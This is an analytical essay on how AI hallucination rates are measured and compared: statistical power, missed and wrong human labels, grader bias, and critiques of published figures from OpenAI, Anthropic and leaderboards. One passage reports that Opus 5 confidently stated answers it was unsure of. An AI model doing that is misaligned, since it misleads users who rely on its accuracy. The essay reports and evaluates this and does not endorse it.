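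Labelling one claim from each of 1,200 answers therefore requires fewer labels than labelling every claim in 165 answers, but it may take longer because the annotator has to read a new answer and source for every label.

Using the same prompts for both models can reduce the number of prompts people need to check, because a hard prompt tends to raise both models' error rates and so affects the gap less. Suppose people label one claim per answer, and the two models' errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 9% one then takes about 850 prompts instead of 1,200.

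Studies are often too small to compare models with similar hallucination rates. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Llama-3-8B hallucinated in 44.7% of answers, 6.7 points more than Gemma-2-9B. With 300 answers from each model, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of that gap, ignoring any precision gained by asking both models the same questions. By the formula, detecting a gap this size would take about 840 answers from each model. The paper describes its labels as a way to test automated labelling methods, not to estimate how often models hallucinate.

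Checking whether the evaluator's error rate differs between two models can take fewer labels than ranking the models. In the second section's example, the evaluator wrongly flags 8% of model A's sound claims and 2% of B's. By the same formula, detecting that difference takes about 200 sound claims per model, while separating the true rates of 6% and 9% takes 1,200 claims per model. The smaller sample would show that the evaluator's ranking can't be trusted, but it would not prove that A is better.

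The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduces a framework that uses one statistical model both to test an automated grader and to answer the main research question. In the accompanying paper, *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) warn that a grader's bias can depend on the type of response, the scoring method and the subject. A statistical model of this kind could include a term for how each grader treats each tested system, to measure unequal treatment directly.

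The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments until March 31, 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, applies mixed models to results from 22 language models. Mixed models can give each question its own difficulty, so they suit data in which errors cluster.

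### What human annotators miss

All these calculations generously assume that the human labels are correct. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. In 27 of them, the researchers gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Only 22 described any quality control, such as a pilot study or annotator training, and only eight supplied all ten details that the survey looked for. Five papers didn't define hallucination, and in one that did, the researchers told annotators to give gibberish the same score as hallucinated text.

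Poor reporting doesn't prove the labels were poor. Twenty of the evaluations reported high agreement and only two reported low agreement, though Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that some researchers left out low figures. The survey also favoured papers that frequently mentioned hallucination and human evaluation, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

High agreement can also hide missed errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbots' answers to medical questions, section by section. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but nearly always because both found no error. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

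Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections, most of them disputed, to medical experts and fact-checkers, all recruited through the online platform Prolific. By these new labels, a single first-round annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors. GPT-5 had caught 71% by the experts' labels and 80% by the fact-checkers', and about 90% of its flags were right. If its flags had been checked against the first annotators' labels, using only the sections where those annotators all agreed, just 2% would have counted as right. A developer relying on those first labels would have rejected a useful evaluator for raising too many false alarms.

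These figures make GPT-5 look more accurate than it is, because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators read its comments before giving a final verdict. They never saw most of the errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators missed. The medical experts also found errors in 173 of the 834 sections where GPT-5 had reported none. The adjudicators' verdicts were an imperfect standard too, since two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

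Existing labels have missed errors in more than one dataset. In MedExpert, an earlier medical dataset, GPT-5 reported errors in sections that the original annotators had left unmarked. Experts confirmed 78% of these errors, although some fell outside what MedExpert set out to label. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers reviewed errors that a language model had proposed in an existing dataset, which raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

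### When the evaluator is right and the label is wrong

Annotators also mark sound claims as hallucinated. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models check 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact that Godbole and Jia used. The researchers then examined 344 items where a model had disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges had approved the model's reasoning. The label was wrong in 117 cases, clearly right in 68 (about a fifth), and ambiguous in the other 159.

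Most of the corrections favoured the claim. The TofuEval-MediaSum sample began with 50 claims labelled supported and 50 labelled unsupported; after the review, 56 were supported, 31 unsupported and 13 ambiguous. Some of the "hallucinations" that gpt-4-turbo missed on that dataset may therefore have been supported claims. The correction can't simply be applied to Godbole and Jia's rates, because Seo and colleagues had removed many items and balanced the labels before the review.

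Correcting the labels also changed which evaluator looked best. A MiniCheck classifier with 7 billion parameters ranked second of nine evaluators on the original labels but fifth on the corrected ones, behind OpenAI's o1 and others it had originally outranked. Relying on the original ranking could therefore have led someone to choose a worse evaluator.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, correcting the labels for two sets of news summaries instead raised the share labelled hallucinated, from 18.4% to 20.5% in one set and from 51.9% to 56.2% in the other. Its adjudicators tended to choose "hallucinated" at any sign of inconsistency, whereas Seo and colleagues set doubtful cases aside.

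That study also helps show when to recheck an evaluator's verdict. In 84 of the adjudicated disputes, the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both differed from the original label. The adjudicators agreed with the two models in 43 of the 44 cases where both reported a hallucination, and in 27 of the 40 where both found none. But when only GPT-5 Mini's verdict differed from the label, the adjudicators agreed with GPT-5 Mini in just 4 of 22 cases.

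The adjudicators were two of the researchers, and they could see the original labels and both models' reasons. If they still disagreed after discussion, the final label came from a vote of five, in which the two models under test cast one vote each. Seo and colleagues' annotators had also read the models' reasoning. Such reviews are good at finding bad labels but poor at measuring the evaluator's accuracy, because a persuasive explanation can sway the reviewer.

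Cecil and Freedman used a better order. Their medical experts judged each section first, then read the comments and revised their verdicts. The study kept both verdicts, so anyone can see how often the comments changed an expert's mind. In a comparison, the comments should also carry no sign of whether a person or a model wrote them.

### When human errors distort the comparison

Human labellers also have a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate, so the algebra for automated evaluators applies to them. If they miss the same share of both models' hallucinations and raise no false alarms, their labels preserve the ranking and the relative reduction but shrink the absolute gap. If labellers catch only 20% of hallucinations, as Cecil and Freedman's first annotators did, true rates of 6% and 9% look like 1.2% and 1.8%. Detecting the difference then takes about 6,400 independent claims per model instead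 of 1,200, so better labelling can save far more work than it adds.

Human labellers, like automated evaluators, can reverse the ranking of two models if they judge one more leniently than the other. For example, they may overlook more errors in fluent, confident text. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove that risk, but requiring labellers to cite a source passage for every claim, including those they label sound, makes it harder to accept a claim just because it sounds right.

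Having an evaluator suggest errors for people to confirm is an efficient way to find more of them, but it can bias the human labels if the evaluator detects one model's errors more often than another's. Suppose that two models both hallucinate in 10% of their claims, and that annotators catch 20% of the hallucinations on their own. The evaluator catches 80% of the first model's hallucinations but only 40% of the second's. If the two searches are independent and adjudicators confirm every real error found, the final labels will show hallucination rates of 8.4% for the first model and 5.2% for the second. The second model will seem to hallucinate 38% less.

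Using several different evaluators to suggest errors reduces this risk, but errors that all of them miss will still go unflagged. It is safer to also have adjudicators check a random sample of each model's undisputed claims against sources. If they find more missed errors in one model's claims than in the other's, the labels need correcting before they can be used to decide which model hallucinates less. Seo and colleagues spent about four minutes on each disputed item, and at that pace one person would need 160 hours to label 1,200 claims from each of two models. Undisputed claims are probably quicker to label, and comparing models that differ widely takes far fewer labels.

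## How well supported are the comparisons that developers and leaderboards publish?

Developers now release new models within weeks of each other. OpenAI published a system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. In October it published an update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). It also published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra and, on 17 November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). At that pace, a developer has to leave most of the checking to automated graders.

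Readers can ask what the developer counted, which evaluator it used, whether people checked that evaluator on both models' outputs, and how large the gap is.

### GPT-5 against o3

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a human check of the automated grader it used to evaluate GPT-5. With web browsing on, OpenAI's models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. According to this grader, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower share of false claims than o3, and the faster gpt-5-main had a 26% lower share than GPT-4o. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

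The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. The grader flagged at most 13% of any of the four models' claims. If people checked a random sample of those claims, the grader's flags could account for only about half of the 25% disagreement. The rest would have to be claims that people called false and the grader passed, which fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than people did. The sample probably contained extra flagged claims or came from other answers. Either would be a reasonable way to look for faults in a grader, but then the 75% wouldn't measure the grader's error rate on ordinary claims.

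OpenAI's explanation of the disagreements is plausible, since Cecil and Freedman's annotators also missed many errors that GPT-5 caught. But OpenAI doesn't report whether its reviewers saw the grader's reasons, which could have swayed them. The finding also mainly concerns how many real errors the grader catches, whereas a comparison between two mostly truthful models depends more on how often it flags correct claims. OpenAI gives only one overall agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether the grader was equally accurate on o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

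The grader's accuracy would have to differ greatly between the two models to explain the whole gap. It flagged 12.7% of o3's claims and a 65% lower share of gpt-5-thinking's, or about 4.5%, a gap of 8.2 points. If 1% of each model's claims were false and the grader caught 80% of those, it would have to wrongly flag about 12% of o3's sound claims and less than 4% of gpt-5-thinking's to produce the published figures. Differences in sensitivity are an even less likely explanation. If 20% of each model's claims were false, the grader's sensitivity would have to be 41 points higher on o3 than on gpt-5-thinking.

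Bespoke-7B treated GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B more unequally than that, but it is a small classifier with no web access, and those two models came from different companies. Gpt-5-thinking very likely makes fewer false claims than o3.

The size of the reduction is less certain and could be larger than OpenAI reported. If the grader caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 2% of correct ones for both models, the true rates would be about 13.7% and 3.1%, a reduction of 77%.

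The comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o uses the same grader but is much weaker. A 26% reduction from 12.9% is a gap of only 3.4 points, and a difference of about that size in the grader's false-alarm rates for the two models would explain all of it. Relying on that claim would require human labels for each model.

OpenAI also reports that gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3, about 4.8% of responses against 22.0%. False alarms could more easily explain this result, even though it looks stronger, because they add up over a long answer. If each response made 20 claims and the grader's errors were independent, one extra false report of a major error per 100 claims for o3 would produce nearly the whole 17-point gap.

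OpenAI used o3 to grade answers to two public sets of prompts, LongFact and FActScore, so o3 checked its own answers as well as GPT-5's. By o3's grading, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. Self-preference and shared mistakes would both have favored o3 and made the improvement look smaller than it was, although o3's web searches while grading should have limited both effects.

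The comparison could be biased in GPT-5's favour if OpenAI trained the model on a similar grader's verdicts. OpenAI says it trained the models to hallucinate less but doesn't describe the reward it used. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA without web access, where the share of wrong answers fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for GPT-5.

### One model, measured twice

It would be tempting to chain such claims together and work out how much less the newest model hallucinates than o3. The figures for GPT-5.2 show why that fails. According to the online magazine AIgazine, OpenAI's card for that model gives these rates for the "Thinking" versions:

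| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In the August card, about 4.5% of the GPT-5 thinking model's claims were false and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. Between the two reports, its claim-level rate fell by three quarters and its response-level rate rose by half. A change in the model alone probably didn't cause this, since fewer false claims should normally mean fewer bad responses. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the grader or the way it extracts claims. Any of those changes could be an improvement, but the rates from the two cards would no longer measure the same thing.

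The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.2's share of false claims is 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. The absolute gaps are 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points. Grader error would explain the entire larger gap if the grader wrongly flagged seven more of every thousand sound claims from GPT-5.1 than from GPT-5.2. Of the OpenAI claims discussed here, these two comparisons most need a check of the grader's accuracy on each model.

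### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a reduction of 66%, and the gap of 8 points is almost as large as the one between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The benchmark appears only as a row in a table, and the post doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to claims, responses or questions. If they refer to claims, the grader's false-alarm rates for the two models would again have to differ by about 8 points to explain the gap. The post also doesn't name the grader for this benchmark, although OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as the grader for a health benchmark.

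Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to *Fortune* that the system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. With 500 independent items, chance alone would give the 4.2% figure a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points for 5,000 items.

The published rates also changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from archived copies of the post, that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% a day later. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra was well ahead throughout. While the lower figures were up, the gap shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 points, but the relative reduction grew from 66% to 79%. When rates are this low, a small shift in both changes the headline reduction a great deal.

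An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the changes were fixes meant to give the best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also found late changes unsurprising and listed randomness in the judge among the causes. A lower false-alarm rate would make both rates fall by similar amounts, but a different reasoning setting could do the same. If scores normally vary by a few points, that variation is several times the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

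According to the post's small print, each score is the best that a model reached at any level of reasoning effort, so a user on a default setting may see a different rate. Picking the best of several runs also makes every model look a little better than it is, and favours a model that OpenAI ran at more settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests hallucination differently, using conversations in which users flagged an error, like those in the GPT-5.5 card. The test measures how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. In that section, OpenAI does not identify the grader, report any human check, or give a sample size.

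OpenAI chose the prompts for this test because earlier models had failed on them, which would bias the comparison against those models even if the grader were perfect. Suppose that two equally good models each answer 10 of 100 prompts wrongly, including 4 that both get wrong. On the 10 prompts that the older model failed, it would make 10 errors and the newer model would make 4, an apparent reduction of 60%. Testing on the newer model's failures instead would make the older model look better by the same amount. The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, because a model doesn't repeat all its errors when it answers again, and because the flagged conversations come from several earlier models.

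Prompt selection need not be the main cause of a reported improvement. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a database of published claims, records two figures that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 Instant. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. If prompt selection were the main cause, the reduction should have been larger on the flagged conversations. But flagged prompts are also hard, and relative reductions tend to be smaller on hard prompts.

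Differences in answer length are less of a concern for Astra than they were for GPT-5.5. In the health section of the same card, OpenAI adjusts scores for length and publishes the average lengths. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters on HealthBench Professional and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 3,228. On the original HealthBench, the two averages were within four characters of each other. If the models' answers are also similar in length in other conversations, shorter answers can't explain much of Astra's lower error rate.

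Two different tests provide decent evidence that Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol. That evidence doesn't extend to other companies' models, because OpenAI published no scores for them on its internal benchmark. OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra's factuality as state-of-the-art in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, a claim the benchmark alone can't support.

Outsiders can't use any checks that OpenAI ran but didn't publish to decide how far to trust the comparison. Still, the missing details aren't evidence that OpenAI skipped the checks or hid a bad result. It published the rather unflattering 75% for GPT-5, and in September it corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

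### Tests with reference answers

Several of the factuality tests that Anthropic reports have fixed answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, covers SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic. The ECLeKTic questions are based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of them wrongly, the lowest share among the models compared. It said "unsure" on another 55.2%, so about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. Whether it hallucinated less than the other models when it answered depends on how often they abstained.

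Anthropic has also published unfavourable comparisons. It reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and has a slightly lower net accuracy score. If net accuracy means right answers minus wrong ones, the number of wrong answers rose by slightly more than the number of right ones. If Mythos 5 also gave more right answers than wrong ones, then Mythos 5.1 gets a slightly larger share of the questions it attempts wrong. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

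A grader with a reference answer has a much simpler task than OpenAI's fact-checker, which must identify claims, search for evidence, assess the quality of that evidence and then determine whether each claim is true. The grader only has to check whether two short answers match, which requires no knowledge of the subject. This helps explain why the spot check of SimpleQA's grader found so few mistakes.

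The largest published differences between current models come from a test of this kind. Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" counts wrong answers per question not answered correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives these rates for three other models:

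| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 4% |

Grading errors can't plausibly explain the difference between 59% and 4%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were also 4%, the grader would have had to mistake 57% of its abstentions and partial answers for wrong answers. Grading errors could explain the 9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though. Mistaking 18% of Astra's abstentions for wrong answers would produce it, and the grader in *FATHOMS-RAG* made that kind of mistake with one setup's answers. Someone should read a sample of both models' answers before ranking those two.

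If wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions instead, the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could reverse, provided Astra is sufficiently more accurate. The Gemini models' lead is safer. Argon can't be wrong on more than 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy, and GPT-6.2 Astra could match that only by answering more than 93% of them correctly. For Carbon, the figures are 11% and 81%.

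Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that combines accuracy and hallucination. According to the comparison site CodingFleet, the index rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong. By that rule, a model with 60% accuracy and a 59% hallucination rate would score about 36, and one with 40% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would score about 38. Buyers who care about both measures could reasonably choose either model, even though the first guesses about 15 times as often when it doesn't have the answer.

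Wrong reference answers also introduce error, and on AA-Omniscience they raise the hallucination rate most for accurate models, because the rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. A model that is right on 70% of questions, wrong on 10% and silent on 20% has a hallucination rate of 33%, and so does a model that is right on 40%, wrong on 20% and silent on 40%. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, so that correct answers to those questions count as errors, the first model's rate rises to about 38% and the second's to about 35%.

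A leaderboard score can also include answers from a model other than the one listed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions. Artificial Analysis kept those answers in the score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The choice could matter even more in a hallucination test, where a refusal would normally count as an abstention and lower the hallucination rate.

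The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't contradict the 4.2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, which is an earlier model on a different test.

### Comparisons that people labelled

A few comparisons of commercial products don't use automated graders. In *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested AI tools for legal research, including some that their makers had advertised as free of hallucinated citations. The researchers fixed their design in advance, put about 200 legal questions to each tool and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

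Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%. The 16-point gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 200 questions per tool its 95% interval is about 8 points either way.

Although the first two tools tied, their hallucination rates differ greatly when only complete answers are counted. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, so about a fifth of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions, so more than 40% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Because Magesh and colleagues published all three categories, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

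Four systems and 200 questions make about 800 answers. Checking them against case law would take 200 hours of expert time, assuming 15 minutes per answer. The questions were deliberately varied and often difficult, and some rested on false premises, so the rates don't show how often a lawyer would meet a hallucination in ordinary work.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

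Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. Many of the answers were to the same 30 or so core questions, so they provide less information than 3,000 unrelated answers would. But the gap is large enough that it would still be clear with a tenth of the answers.

Most of Gemini's deficit came from missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing. An entirely true answer can still fail on sourcing, so the study still does not compare hallucination rates. The journalists also tested free versions of the assistants from the spring of 2025, and Google has replaced its models several times since. Gemini's last place in this study is therefore compatible with the very low hallucination rates of two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience, because the findings concern different products and mostly different faults.
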